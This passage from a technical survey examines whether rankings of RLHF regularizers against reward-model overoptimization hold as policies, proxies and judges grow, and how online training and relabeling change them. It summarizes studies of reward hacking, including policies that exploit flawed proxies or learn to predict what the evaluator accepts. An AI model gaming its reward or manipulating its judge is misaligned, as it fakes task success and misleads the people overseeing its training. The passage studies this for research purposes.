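The regularizer comparisons discussed so far used policies of at most 6.9 billion parameters. Their rankings help a large developer only if they hold for larger policies. The main evidence that policy size matters little comes from a short experiment by Gao and colleagues.

Gao and colleagues optimized two policies, with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters, against the same 12-million-parameter proxy. The larger policy started with a higher gold score and gained less from optimization. Both gold scores peaked at almost the same KL divergence from the starting policy, although the researchers had thought the larger policy might overoptimize much faster. The gap between proxy and gold scores, which they use to gauge how far a policy exploits the proxy, was also almost the same. A 3-billion-parameter proxy gave similar results. The larger policy also had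 a lower KL divergence after the same number of PPO steps.

Gao and colleagues suggest that preference training works like Bayesian inference, with the reference policy as the prior. A larger policy would then better model the human demonstrations it learned from, without exploiting flaws in the proxy any more than a smaller one.

Under the exact solution for the reverse KL penalty, the result depends only on how often the reference policy gives each response and on how the proxy and the judge score it, so policy size matters only if it changes those frequencies.

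A small change in response frequencies can change a ranking. In the earlier example with three responses, the reference policy gave C, the bad response that the proxy overrates, with probability 0.001. The table shows results for different values of that probability, with B's held at 0.099 and each penalty tuned to its best strength.

| Reference probability of C | Best gold score, reverse KL | Best gold score, chi-squared |
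|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.119 | 0.940 |
| 0.001 | 0.095 | 0.450 |
| 0.002 | 0.089 | 0.089 |

If a larger policy gave C twice as often, the chi-squared penalty's lead would disappear, because any optimization would lower the gold score and both methods would do best at the reference policy. If it gave C a tenth as often, the lead would more than double. We don't know in general whether a larger policy would give C more or less often.

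The experiment by Gao and colleagues can't settle this, because they ran it without a KL penalty and so had no regularizers to rank. They also list testing only two policy sizes as a limitation.

They also warn that policies able to manipulate the judge could bring abrupt changes that break their scaling laws. Comparing two policies that differ fivefold in size can't rule out that this ability appears only in much larger models.

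### Sudden changes as agents grow

Abrupt changes have occurred in much simpler systems. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, trained reinforcement learning agents in simulations of traffic, pandemic policy and blood glucose control, and on an Atari game. They wrote nine flawed proxy rewards and varied the size of the agents' networks by a factor of 100 to 10,000, depending on the environment. The true reward fell as the networks grew in five of the nine cases, and in four of those it fell suddenly at some network size.

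In one traffic simulation, the true goal was a short average commute, but the proxy rewarded high average speed. Small networks merged the car they controlled onto a highway, which slowed the other cars slightly. Larger networks stopped the car on the ramp. The cars on the highway then kept their speed, which raised the average speed, but the stopped car never arrived and the average commute grew longer.

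In this case, the proxy and true rewards were negatively correlated, so a correlation check could have given a warning. In every other case they were positively correlated, and agents still exploited some of the proxies. Comparing regularizers on the small traffic networks would not have revealed the problem, because those networks did not exploit the flaw. A stronger penalty could only have slowed their learning, so the weakest penalty would probably have looked best. For networks above the threshold, a penalty that kept the car moving could have been the better choice.

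These agents differ greatly from language models, though. In the traffic case above, Pan and colleagues' trusted baseline network had a single hidden layer of four units. The proxies were also fixed formulas rather than learned models. Making the agents larger did no harm in four of the nine cases. In the Atari game, the proxy rewarded surviving while shooting as little as possible, and larger agents generally survived longer and also scored more points.

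Studies of language models disagree about the effect of policy size. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained policies of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters on medical prompts. A weak model, GPT-4o mini, checked each response against a list of criteria and supplied the reward. A panel of three much stronger models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) checked the same responses. All three policies earned similar rewards from the weak checker, and the larger ones scored higher with the panel. But as training went on, the share of newly credited criteria that the panel rejected grew at a comparable rate at every size. This agrees with Gao and colleagues' result and extends it to larger policies and better judges.

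In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), larger policies exploited the reward less. The lowest rate in that comparison was still 11.9%, from a 32-billion-parameter policy trained with an improved reward.

*Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) describes the opposite trend in a coding environment, where its measure of hacking rose from 0.48 at 7 billion parameters to 0.65 at 14 billion. Visible reward hacking appeared only in models that could measurably reason about the evaluator, for instance by predicting what it would accept. This is closer to the manipulation that worried Gao and colleagues.

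Policies may exploit rewards for different reasons, which would reconcile these results. As policies grow, they should exploit rewards less because they can't do the task and more because they can predict how the evaluator scores. If so, a regularizer tested only on small policies has mostly been tested against the first kind of exploitation.

### Growing the policy and the proxy together

Developers usually have large proxies as well as large policies. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic studied both, using seven model sizes from 13 million to 52 billion parameters. They split their human comparisons in half and trained a proxy on each half. They then optimized policies against one proxy and scored them with the other, which had not been trained on the policies' outputs.

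The two proxies agreed early in training, but the second later gave lower scores than the first. Larger proxies were more robust. In one set of runs, all seven policies trained against a 52-billion-parameter proxy. In another, each policy trained against a proxy of its own size, and the runs with small proxies eventually scored poorly on the largest proxy. So a small policy can show much more overoptimization with an equally small proxy than with a large one. A testbed that pairs small policies with small proxies may therefore exaggerate how much overoptimization a regularizer has to prevent.

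Bai and colleagues also found that for much of training, the proxy score rose roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence, and that the lines for different policy sizes were roughly parallel. They suggested that a developer could therefore train a small policy and use its gain to predict that of a large one. This method covers only the proxy score while it is still rising steadily, and it can't predict where human ratings peak.

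The experiment has several limitations. The two proxies may share errors, as Bai and colleagues acknowledge. Nearly all the comparisons involved responses from 52-billion-parameter models, so the small policies' responses were out of distribution for the proxies, and some of the small runs became unstable. The policies could write at most 32 tokens per response, which leaves little room for failures such as padding.

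The experiment also provides little evidence about regularizers. Bai and colleagues set the KL coefficient to 0.001, and the divergence was usually below 100 nats, so the penalty usually reduced the reward by less than 0.1. They thought the penalty might be unnecessary. Their largest policies were nearly unregularized apart from PPO's own limit on each update.

Other results from the same work show why small models can mislead. Preference training lowered the smaller models' scores on standard language tests but raised the scores of the 13- and 52-billion-parameter models when the prompt contained no examples. Bai and colleagues warn that naively extrapolating from research on small models alone could lead to wrong conclusions. They add that their data came from 52-billion-parameter models, which might have favored the large policies.

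Bai and colleagues also tested how sensitive the proxies were to the weight on harmlessness data in training. Raising the weight tenfold reduced accuracy on helpfulness by 7.4% for the smallest proxy and 1.5% for the largest. If policies behave the same way, the differences between regularizers may shrink at scale, but they did not test this.

### Accurate judges that train worse policies

Training signals increasingly come from language-model judges, some of which reason before giving a verdict. Raychev and colleagues tested how the size and type of judge affect the policy. They fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter gold model on 21,000 pairs of Reddit stories, and it agreed with the votes on 79% of held-out pairs. They then trained proxy judges of 0.6, 1.7, 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters on the gold model's verdicts for other story pairs.

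At each size, they used supervised learning to train one judge to give only a verdict, and a form of reinforcement learning to train another to reason first. On stories written by people, the reasoning judges agreed with the gold model more often at every size. Training raised the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge's agreement from 60.0% to 83.2%.

They then used the judges to train policies with online DPO. The gold model compared stories from different checkpoints, and Raychev and colleagues converted its verdicts into Elo ratings, in which a lead of 100 points means a 64% chance of winning a comparison. The table gives the highest rating reached with the bare-verdict judge minus the highest reached with the other kind of judge.

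| Policy | Judge | Lead of bare-verdict judge (Elo) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 4B | −35 | −134 to 49 |
| 1.7B | 4B | 113 | 43 to 176 |
| 4B | 0.6B | 41 | −32 to 104 |
| 4B | 1.7B | 145 | 104 to 239 |
| 4B | 4B | 135 | 49 to 241 |
| 4B | 8B | 41 | −67 to 143 |
| 4B | 14B | 269 | 128 to 488 |
| 8B | 4B | 302 | 158 to 573 |

Training against the less accurate kind of judge produced the better policy in seven of the eight settings, but only five of the intervals exclude zero. The intervals reflect only the resampling of stored match results. Each row compares one training run of each kind, so a different random seed could change the order in the closer rows.

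The more accurate checkpoint of a judge also did not always train the better policy. The 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge agreed with the gold model 79.2% of the time after 250 training steps and 82.3% after 300, but the 250-step version trained a better policy.

The accuracy figures come from human-written stories, while the policy's stories change throughout training. Policies trained with reasoning judges lost an average of 130 Elo points between their peak and the end of the run, compared with 60 for bare-verdict judges. This is consistent with reasoning judges performing worse on unfamiliar stories. But the two kinds of judge were trained differently, so we can't attribute the reversal to reasoning itself.

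The gold model may also have favored the bare-verdict judges. It gives bare verdicts itself and belongs to the same Qwen3 family as the proxies. Raychev and colleagues suggest that on unfamiliar stories, fine-tuned judges may fall back on the preferences of the models they started from. The gold model and the bare-verdict judges could then share those preferences, and part of these judges' advantage would reflect that similarity instead of better stories. Raychev and colleagues did not test this explanation.

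Their check with a larger judge, a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters, was inconclusive overall. It compared the checkpoint from each side that the gold model rated highest, using 40 prompts in each of two settings. The bare-verdict side won 42 of the 80 comparisons.

The two settings are more informative separately. Their Elo leads of 135 and 269 points imply that the gold model would prefer the bare-verdict side 69% and 82% of the time. The larger judge preferred it 42.5% and 62.5% of the time (17 of 40 and 25 of 40). The uncertainty ranges overlap slightly, but the bare-verdict side's advantage is probably smaller than the gold model's scores indicate. The measured advantage might have been smaller still with a judge from another model family or with human raters.

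### Earlier peaks and weaker penalties

With a 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge, the largest policy reached the highest peak gold rating but declined soonest. The 8-billion-parameter policy peaked around step 130, the 4-billion-parameter policy around step 320, and the two smaller ones around step 460, near the end of the run. With bare-verdict judges, larger policies simply achieved higher gold ratings.

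This seems to conflict with the finding that policy size doesn't affect the peak, but Gao and colleagues compared KL divergences, while Raychev and colleagues compared training steps. A larger policy could reach the same divergence in fewer steps. Raychev and colleagues don't use their KL records to settle the question because the records were smoothed and otherwise processed in ways they can't fully reconstruct.

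Either way, the timing affects how a regularizer compares with others at a fixed step. At step 460, a penalty that slows training would hold back the smallest policy, which is still improving, but could protect the largest, which peaked much earlier. The ranking of two regularizers could therefore reverse as the policy grows, even if neither regularizer changes otherwise.

Increasing the judge's size helped even when the judge was already larger than the policy. For a 4-billion-parameter policy trained with judges that gave only a verdict, the average rating of the five best checkpoints was 1467 with a judge of equal size, 1513 with an 8-billion-parameter judge and 1630 with a 14-billion-parameter one. Size helped less consistently with reasoning judges, where the 8-billion-parameter judge led to a slightly higher rating than the 14-billion-parameter one, 1488 to 1437.

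The best way to divide parameters between policy and judge also depended on the type of judge. With judges that gave only a verdict, an 8-billion-parameter policy and a 4-billion-parameter judge did better than the reverse, 1645 to 1513. With reasoning judges, the smaller policy and larger judge did better, 1488 to 1402.

Raychev and colleagues also varied the strength of regularization in DPO, using $\beta$ values of 0.1, 0.02, 0.01, 0.005 and 0.002 with a bare-verdict judge. The weakest regularization, $\beta = 0.002$, scored best. Among the checkpoints with KL records, the peak gold rating was 1122 at that setting and 357 at $\beta = 0.1$. Ratings did not rise with every reduction in $\beta$, since 0.02 did slightly better than 0.01.

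This doesn't mean a large developer should use almost no regularization. The recorded divergence at the highest peak was only 0.89 nats, about as far as best-of-5 or best-of-6 sampling would move the policy. A sweep that ends while the gold rating is still rising will usually favor the weakest penalty, because it lets the policy move furthest. The best penalty could be even smaller, and Raychev and colleagues claim only that smaller was better within the range they tested.

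Still, the result differs greatly from that of the DPO experiment by Huang and colleagues, in which $\beta = 0.005$ did far worse than 0.05. Even the simplest ranking, between strong and weak versions of the same penalty, reversed between the two testbeds. The reason is unclear because the experiments differ in task, policy size, judge and data collection.

### Regularizers across policy sizes

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to vary policy size while comparing regularizers. The closest ones compare penalties on small policies:

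- *Divergence based Ranked Preference Alignment for LLMs* (2026) compares several divergences on a model with 0.5 billion parameters. Reverse KL and total variation (half the summed absolute change in probabilities) did best. The measure was how well the model ranked given responses, which need not match the quality of what it writes.
- *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) includes a comparison of KL penalties by gold score. Periodically replacing the reference policy with the current one beat both a fixed penalty and one that weakens over time. The test of how often to do this used a policy with 1 billion parameters.
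- *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) compares a new method with KL penalties of several strengths. It varies the size of the proxy over three scales, and the new method avoided overoptimization at all of them.

*Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO* (2026) used models of 2.7 to 4 billion parameters and says that transfer to larger models remains to be verified. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) justifies its small policy partly by noting that policy size did not affect the shape of the curve in previous work. That is reasonable for the shape, but the two-size experiment by Gao and colleagues did not compare regularizers, so it can't justify assuming that policy size doesn't affect their ranking.

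The 2024 study by Rafailov and colleagues comes closest to a direct test, since IPO's resistance to decline was most noticeable in the largest policy they tested. This suggests that how methods rank can depend on policy size even between 1 and 6.9 billion parameters, although GPT-4 was the only judge.

Another kind of safeguard, training a model to be consistent with itself, had the opposite effect on reward hacking at a larger scale. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) tests such methods on models deliberately given bad habits. At 7 to 20 billion parameters, they reduced reward hacking in 58% of runs. At 70 billion, they reduced it in none, and reward hacking rose by 23% on average. Other bad habits, such as the broad misbehavior that can follow narrow harmful training, responded better at the larger size. The experiment had only ten runs per habit at 70 billion parameters,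 and consistency training is not a KL penalty. Even so, a developer who relied on the small-model results would have chosen a method that made reward hacking worse in the larger model.

### When no stronger judge exists

The leading developers generally don't publish the parameter counts of their flagship models, so outsiders can't say exactly how much larger those models are than the policies in these experiments. For a rough comparison, the Qwen3 model that Raychev and colleagues used for their final check has 235 billion parameters, 34 times as many as the largest policy in the regularizer comparisons, though it uses only about 22 billion of them for any one token. Parameter counts are also a crude guide to capability, since a newer model can be much more capable than an older one of the same size.

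A more basic difficulty is that the testbed needs a judge that can reliably recognize quality in the policy's responses. Researchers usually use a gold model that is larger or more capable than the policy. The panel in the medical experiment could expose the weak checker's mistakes because its members were far stronger than the 32-billion-parameter policy. A developer training the strongest model has no stronger model to put on the panel.

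The developer could still run the testbed, because any model can define a gold score, and could still measure how the proxy and gold scores diverge. But the gold score would be a worse guide to quality. A policy that is better than its judge at the task can make mistakes that the judge misses, so a regularizer that encourages such mistakes would look better than it is.

The testbed also needs a gap between the proxy and the gold model. Larger proxies overoptimize less, and a developer's real proxy may already be as large as the best available gold model. Such a proxy could copy the gold model so well that little overoptimization remains to measure, much as the decline vanished when Dubois and colleagues used a single GPT-4 prompt as judge. To restore overoptimization, researchers would have to shrink the proxy or its training data, and they would then be testing the regularizers on a weaker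 proxy than the one the developer uses.

Human raters don't depend on a stronger model, but they can approve wrong answers when checking takes more time or skill than they have. Tasks with checkable answers, such as programs that must pass thorough tests, avoid this problem, but only for the aspects of quality that the tests cover.

The most practical option may be to train the developer's previous model in the testbed and use its newest model as the gold judge. Regularizers would then be tested on a policy only one generation behind, much closer to the target than an 8-billion-parameter model. But this design would miss any ability to manipulate judges that first appears in the newest model, which is where Gao and colleagues expected their results to be least reliable.

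## From fixed data to online reinforcement learning

The evidence for the chi-squared penalty comes from DPO on a fixed dataset. In PPO and similar algorithms, the policy trains on responses it has just generated, so each update changes which responses the proxy scores next.

In the earlier three-response example, the reference policy produces C, the bad response that the proxy overrates, once per thousand samples, so a dataset of 1,000 pairs from that policy contains C about twice. An online policy that has learned to answer C 9% of the time produces it 90 times per thousand samples, and each high score from the proxy makes C more common. Online training therefore repeatedly samples errors that rarely appear in a fixed dataset.

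A developer can also refresh the labels by collecting new comparisons on the current policy's responses and retraining the proxy. This matters a great deal for regularizers, because new samples scored by an old proxy give the policy more chances to exploit it. Retraining corrects the proxy on the responses the policy now produces.

### Where the regularizer acts

Let $w = \pi/\pi_{\text{ref}}$ again be the factor by which training has changed a response's probability. The reverse KL penalty is often part of the reward, as in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, by Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, so the policy's reward is the proxy score minus $\beta \log w$. Since $\log w$ is a sum over the tokens (words or pieces of words) in the response, PPO can penalize each token separately. It computes these penalties when the policy writes the responses and keeps them fixed while it makes several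 passes over the batch.

A developer can instead put the penalty in the loss. The training objective in *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) includes a term with the proxy scores and separately subtracts $\beta$ times the KL divergence. The penalty then changes with the policy on every pass over the batch. PPO's limit on updates applies to the proxy term but not to the penalty.

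For reverse KL, the two versions push the policy in the same direction on the first pass and drift apart afterwards. For chi-squared they can differ from the start. The gradient of a penalty $\sum p f(w)$ is the average of $f'(w)\nabla\log\pi$ over the policy's own responses, so the correct charge to put in the reward is $f'(w)$. An obvious alternative is $f(w)/w$, the quantity whose average equals the penalty. For reverse KL these are $\log w + 1$ and $\log w$, and the constant makes no difference. For chi-squared they are very different:

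| Change in probability ($w$) | Reverse KL charge, $\log w$ | Chi-squared, correct charge, $w-1$ | Chi-squared, naive charge, $(w-1)^2/2w$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −2.3 | −0.9 | 4.05 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 2.3 | 9 | 4.05 |

The naive version penalizes a response that has become ten times rarer as much as one that has become ten times more common, which makes the rarer one rarer still.

Response length causes another problem. If training makes each of 200 tokens 5% more likely, the reverse KL penalty is 9.8 whether it is summed over tokens or computed for the whole response. The chi-squared penalty is 10 when summed over tokens but about 17,000 when computed for the whole response. "Chi-squared in the reward" can therefore mean at least two different penalties, and a result for one may not hold for the other.

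In DPO and IPO, the regularizer is part of an implicit preference model. Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, use the IPO loss, which for a winning response with factor $w_+$ and a losing one with factor $w_-$ is

$$(\log w_+ - \log w_- - c)^2$$

where the target $c$ sets the strength of regularization. A small $c$ keeps the two factors close together. Making both responses ten times more likely leaves the loss unchanged, so the loss controls drift only through the gaps between pairs. The mixed chi-squared penalty replaces $\log w$ with $w + \log w$, which does respond to a shared rise. If the factors go from 2 and 1 to 20 and 10, the ordinary gap stays at 0.69 and the mixed one grows from 1.69 to 10.69, so the loss soon stops pushing the pair apart.

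This control uses the same formula in both settings, but with a fixed dataset it applies only to the pairs in the data, while with online sampling it applies to pairs that the current policy generates.

### PPO's limit on each update

PPO has a restraint that offline DPO lacks. For each sampled response, it computes the advantage, which is roughly how much better the response scored than the policy's average, and multiplies it by the ratio of the response's new probability to its probability when the policy wrote it. PPO clips that ratio, typically to between 0.8 and 1.2. Once an update has made a good response 1.2 times as likely, raising its probability further adds nothing to the objective, and neither does lowering a bad response's probability below 0.8 times its original value.

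Clipping is applied relative to the policy at the start of each batch, so it limits how fast the policy moves but not how far it ends up from the reference policy. A response whose probability rises 20% in every batch is about 9,100 times as likely after 50 batches.

In experiments by Gao and colleagues, this limit seemed to reduce overoptimization more than the explicit penalty did, and they had no explanation for the difference.

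The three-response example suggests one. Suppose each update can change a response's probability by at most 20%, upward if its proxy score is above the policy's average and downward if it is below. B and C both start above average, so their probabilities rise by the same factor, and C stays about a hundredth as common as B even though its proxy score is ten times higher. For the first nine updates, both gain the full 20%. After that they gain less, because the added probability must come from A, which can lose only 20% of its own per update. After 17 updates, the policy answers B 91% of the time and C 0.9% of the time. The policy's gold score is then 0.86, compared with 0.45 for the best chi-squared policy and 0.095 for the best reverse KL policy.

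After that, the average proxy score exceeds B's, and only C's probability rises. Sixteen updates later, the gold score is below zero. Limiting how fast the policy changes therefore delays exploitation of the proxy, which helps only if the developer stops training in time.

Real clipping is looser than in this example, because it removes the incentive to go further without forbidding it, and a policy might not sample C for many updates. Still, the example shows how a per-update limit can hold back outliers that the reverse KL penalty allows.

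The explicit penalty is often too weak to matter by comparison. Wolf and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.0001, so even at a KL divergence of 200 nats the average penalty is only 0.02. Their policies were close to unregularized apart from the clipping. If large developers train in a similar way, the comparison of chi-squared with reverse KL in offline DPO leaves out clipping, the main restraint on the policy online.

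### What fresh labels should add

Gao and colleagues used their formula for reinforcement learning to predict the benefit of retraining the proxy on fresh labels. Suppose the policy travels a total distance $d = \sqrt{K}$ in $k$ rounds, with a new proxy for each. Each round covers $d/k$ and adds $\frac{d}{k}(a - b\log\frac{d}{k})$ to the gold score. Adding up the $k$ rounds gives

$$R_k(d) = d\left(a - b\log\frac{d}{k}\right) = d\,(a - b\log d) + b\,d\log k$$

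Retraining therefore adds $b\,d\log k$. The derivation assumes that $a$ and $b$ stay the same in every round and that distances add up across rounds. Gao and colleagues based the second assumption on their observation that KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the number of steps.

With the earlier illustrative values, $a = 0.6$ and $b = 0.25$, a single round peaks at 1.01 at a distance of 4.06. Four rounds give 2.42 at the same distance, and their peak is four times as high and four times as far out, at 263 nats.

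Such gains can't continue indefinitely, and Gao and colleagues expect the formula to fail beyond some number of rounds. Many short rounds rely on the formula near zero distance, where it is least reliable. Gao and colleagues also note that retraining doesn't reduce the losses captured by $a$, such as those from noise in the proxy.

The prediction complicates the ranking of regularizers. The extra term is proportional to $b$, so fresh labels help most where the gold score would otherwise fall fastest. Suppose regularizer A gives $a = 0.6$ and $b = 0.25$, and the more cautious regularizer B gives $a = 0.5$ and $b = 0.15$. The table shows their gold scores at a distance of 4 (16 nats).

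| Rounds of labels | Regularizer A | Regularizer B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.01 | 1.17 |
| 2 | 1.71 | 1.58 |
| 4 | 2.40 | 2.00 |

B performs better in the usual testbed, which has one round of labels, but worse once there is a second round. A regularizer that is useful because it slows the decline in gold reward helps less when the developer keeps correcting the proxy reward model.

### Four rounds of relabeling

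Wolf and colleagues ran the experiment that Gao and colleagues left to future work. They trained a 410-million-parameter policy on AlpacaFarm instructions, using proxy reward models of 70 or 160 million parameters and a gold reward model of 7 billion. In each of four rounds, the latest policy generated responses to 1,000 instructions and the gold model labeled them. They then trained a new proxy and ran 6,000 PPO steps. They repeated nearly every configuration with eight random seeds.

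In the first round, the gold score collapsed beyond about 200 nats of divergence and became negative. When each round restarted from the reference policy, the score stayed positive in later rounds even at high divergence. Gains shrank after three rounds for most methods, and some overoptimization remained after four.

Training the proxy on all the data collected so far worked best, especially between 50 and 200 nats. Some of that gain may come from having more data rather than fresher data, because the first round's 1,000 comparisons were fewer than the roughly 2,000 that proxies needed in Gao and colleagues' experiments. But a proxy trained only on the latest 1,000 comparisons also clearly beat the first round's proxy, so fresher data helps even when the amount stays the same.

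The experiment is only a loose test of the $b\,d\log k$ formula. The most robust setup started every round from the reference policy, so distances did not accumulate across rounds. The setup closest to the formula started each round from the previous round's policy, and it did worst. Its policy overoptimized again in the second round, its responses lost variety, and its average gold score did not rise above zero in the third and fourth rounds.

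This is consistent with the formula, which describes short rounds that end before the proxy fails, whereas each round here ran long past that point. But it shows that collecting new labels isn't enough to recover from overoptimization. Starting each round partway between the previous round's initial and final policies gave steady improvement, but never did as well as restarting from the reference policy.

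The assumption of constant coefficients also looks doubtful. When data accumulated across rounds, the gap between proxy and gold scores narrowed from round to round, which suggests that $b$ was shrinking. The logarithm predicts gently diminishing returns, with the fourth round adding about 42% as much as the second. Wolf and colleagues did not fit the formula, so we can't tell from their results whether the gains slowed at that rate or faster.

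Their comparison of ensembles comes closest to ranking regularizers under relabeling. With 70-million-parameter proxies, averaging the proxies from all rounds was no better than using the latest one, although ensembles clearly led in the single-round testbed. With 160-million-parameter proxies, averaging and worst-case optimization both improved and approached the best method by the fourth round. These ensembles differ from the single-round ones because their members learned from different policies' responses, and an old proxy may be wrong about new responses. Even so, the ensembles' advantage seems to depend on how the developer collects data.

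### The same loss with fixed and fresh samples

Tang and colleagues at Google DeepMind isolated the effect of fresh samples by training policies with the IPO loss in two ways that differed only in where the responses came from. The offline version used the responses in a fixed dataset. The online version drew pairs from the current policy, and a proxy preference model trained on the same dataset chose the winner. Neither version received new labels.

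They compared the two versions on four tasks: summarization, helpfulness, harmlessness and conversations from Chatbot Arena. A gold preference model judged each policy against a fixed baseline. On all four tasks, both versions' win rates rose and then fell as KL divergence increased. The online version generally won more often at the same divergence, and its peak win rate was higher on every task, with a wider margin on summarization and helpfulness.

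Tuning is unlikely to explain the online version's advantage, because it favored the offline version. Tang and colleagues pooled the offline results over a sweep of hyperparameters, but used a single setting for the online version and did not tune it extensively. However, the study used open datasets, did not include state-of-the-art models, and used a model as the judge throughout.

The researchers found that neither broader coverage nor better responses in the fixed dataset convincingly explained the gap, and that larger policies did not close it. Offline data that resembled the starting policy's own responses did help. Training on such data imitates the first stage of online training.

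They also found that offline policies were better at picking the winner of a given pair but worse at writing responses, and that the two skills had little correlation. This weakens the offline ranking that favored reverse KL and total variation, which was based on how well models ranked given responses.

Both versions used the same loss and implied divergence, but their curves of win rate against KL divergence differed. A regularizer's performance at a given KL divergence therefore also depends on how the policy gets its samples. Tang and colleagues compared the two versions with only one loss, so we can't tell whether fresh samples would help another divergence by the same amount.

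### Correcting the proxy without new labels

Ackermann and colleagues tried to get some of the benefit of fresh labels by reusing old ones. They retrain the proxy on the original comparisons but give more weight to pairs that the current policy is more likely to generate. The weight is $w_+ w_-$, the product of the two responses' probability ratios between the current and reference policies. With unlimited data, this gives the best fit for the current policy instead of the reference policy.

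In practice such weights vary wildly, so they raised the weights to the power 0.001. A pair that has become $e^{100}$ times as likely then counts only about 1.1 times as much. This weighting hardly changes the proxy's training data, so most of the method's advantage probably comes from elsewhere.

An ablation on summarization supports this. The researchers kept the old proxy and made only the method's other change, which moves the reference point of the KL penalty to the most recent stage's policy. Their gold model judged the results:

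| Method | Win rate (%) |
|---|---|
| PPO | 59.6 |
| PPO, resetting the value function and optimizer | 60.0 |
| PPO, moving the KL reference | 67.5 |
| Full method, two stages | 68.6 |
| Full method, three stages | 71.7 |

Moving the reference accounts for about two thirds of the three-stage gain. Each row comes from one random seed, and PPO's win rate had a standard deviation of 2.7 points across three seeds in the main experiment, so the order of the two rows near 68% is uncertain.

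In theory, moving the reference is equivalent to weakening the penalty. If the proxy stays the same and each stage reaches its exact optimum, $m$ stages multiply probabilities by $e^{mr/\beta}$ (up to a constant), as would a single stage with a penalty of $\beta/m$. Ackermann and colleagues therefore tried other values of $\beta$ for ordinary PPO. This improved the gold score but did not match the full method, whose own $\beta$ they left untuned. They did not compare the tuned PPO with moving the reference alone, so a good $\beta$ might have worked as well as moving the reference.

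Their results also allow a comparison of offline DPO with online training across six combinations of task and policy. The table gives the win rate against the dataset's responses, according to the gold model.

| Task | Policy | DPO (%) | PPO (%) | Corrected method, three stages (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | Pythia 1B | 43.7 | 62.9 | 73.6 |
| Summaries | Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 76.1 | 80.5 | 89.6 |
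| Summaries | Pythia 2.8B | 64.8 | 47.3 | 75.4 |
| Summaries | Pythia 6.9B | 70.3 | 64.9 (GRPO) | 79.8 |
| Short chat | Pythia 1B | 12.4 | 21.3 | 24.5 |
| Short chat | Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 67.6 | 66.1 | 69.5 |

GRPO is a method related to PPO that judges each response against others for the same prompt. The corrected method beat both DPO and ordinary online training in every comparison. When DPO and ordinary online training were compared with each other, each won three times, and DPO's wins included summarization with the two largest policies.

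These results are less consistent than the steady online advantage Tang and colleagues found, probably because DPO and PPO differ in much more than their samples and were not compared at matched divergence. Only the first row averages several seeds. Even so, the ranking of two methods with a 1-billion-parameter policy reversed at 2.8 billion parameters on the same task with the same gold model.

### A proxy that reads the policy's internal states

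Huang, Xia and colleagues propose R2M, a method that updates the proxy at every training step. The proxy receives the policy's hidden states (the internal numbers it computes while processing a response), so its scores can reflect changes in the policy. At each step, the policy writes several responses per prompt. The researchers treat the highest-scoring response as the winner and the lowest-scoring as the loser, and update a small part of the proxy on that pair. An extra loss term spreads out the scores within each group of responses.

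The R2M paper tests the method with GRPO and RLOO, which compares each response's score with the average of the others in its group. The table gives the RLOO results, including those for a control that updates the proxy's scoring layer on the proxy's own labels, without the policy's hidden states. GPT-4 judged the summaries against reference summaries. The chat figures come from AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark that uses a language model as judge and adjusts for the judge's preference for long answers.

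| Task | Policy | RLOO (%) | RLOO, scoring layer only (%) | RLOO with R2M (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | Pythia 2.8B | 75.3 | 66.9 | 81.6 |
| Chat | Qwen 2.5 3B | 21.9 | 23.2 | 24.8 |
| Chat | Llama 3 8B | 28.4 | 31.0 | 34.5 |

The control shows the risk of a proxy that labels its own training data. If the proxy overrates C, it picks C as the winner and learns to overrate it more. On summaries, this kind of update lowered RLOO's result by more than eight points. R2M avoided this loss, and its proxy's accuracy on held-out comparisons rose from 72.3% to 78.6% in the Llama runs. The hidden states evidently carry useful information, but R2M adds no new judgments of quality, so it can't correct a mistake that the proxy makes consistently.

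R2M policies also drifted further from the reference policy than ordinary RLOO policies, but scored higher. With a better proxy, the best distance from the reference may be larger, so a penalty tuned for the old proxy could keep the policy too close to the reference. The researchers did not compare penalties or report scores at matched divergence.

### Do the rankings of divergences hold online?

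None of these studies tests whether an offline ranking of divergences holds online with the same tasks and tuning. Such a comparison may exist elsewhere, but these studies examine other choices, and no humans evaluated the trained policies.

| Study | Source of labels during training | Judge | What the researchers varied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wolf and colleagues | gold model, new in each round | 7B gold reward model | data, proxies, starting policy |
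| Tang and colleagues | fixed dataset or a proxy trained on it | gold preference model | fixed or fresh samples |
| Ackermann and colleagues | original labels, reweighted | 8B gold reward model; GPT-4.1 Nano in one test | proxy weights, KL reference, $\beta$ |
| Huang, Xia and colleagues | the proxy itself | GPT-4 and benchmarks with a language-model judge | design of the proxy |

Raychev and colleagues tested the strength of the reverse KL penalty online in a DPO sweep, and the weakest penalty did best. Moving the reference policy helped in experiments by Ackermann and colleagues and in the 2026 experiments on gradient regularization, which also used gold scores. Neither result is evidence about chi-squared.

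Whether chi-squared's advantage would grow or shrink online probably depends on how often the developer relabels. Offline, the advantage was large only when DPO trained too long or with too weak a penalty. Frequent relabeling and PPO's clipping both guard against these problems, so chi-squared should add less when a developer uses them. If the proxy stays fixed while the policy keeps sampling, the policy reaches the rare responses that the proxy overrates. Chi-squared penalizes these most heavily, so its advantage could grow.

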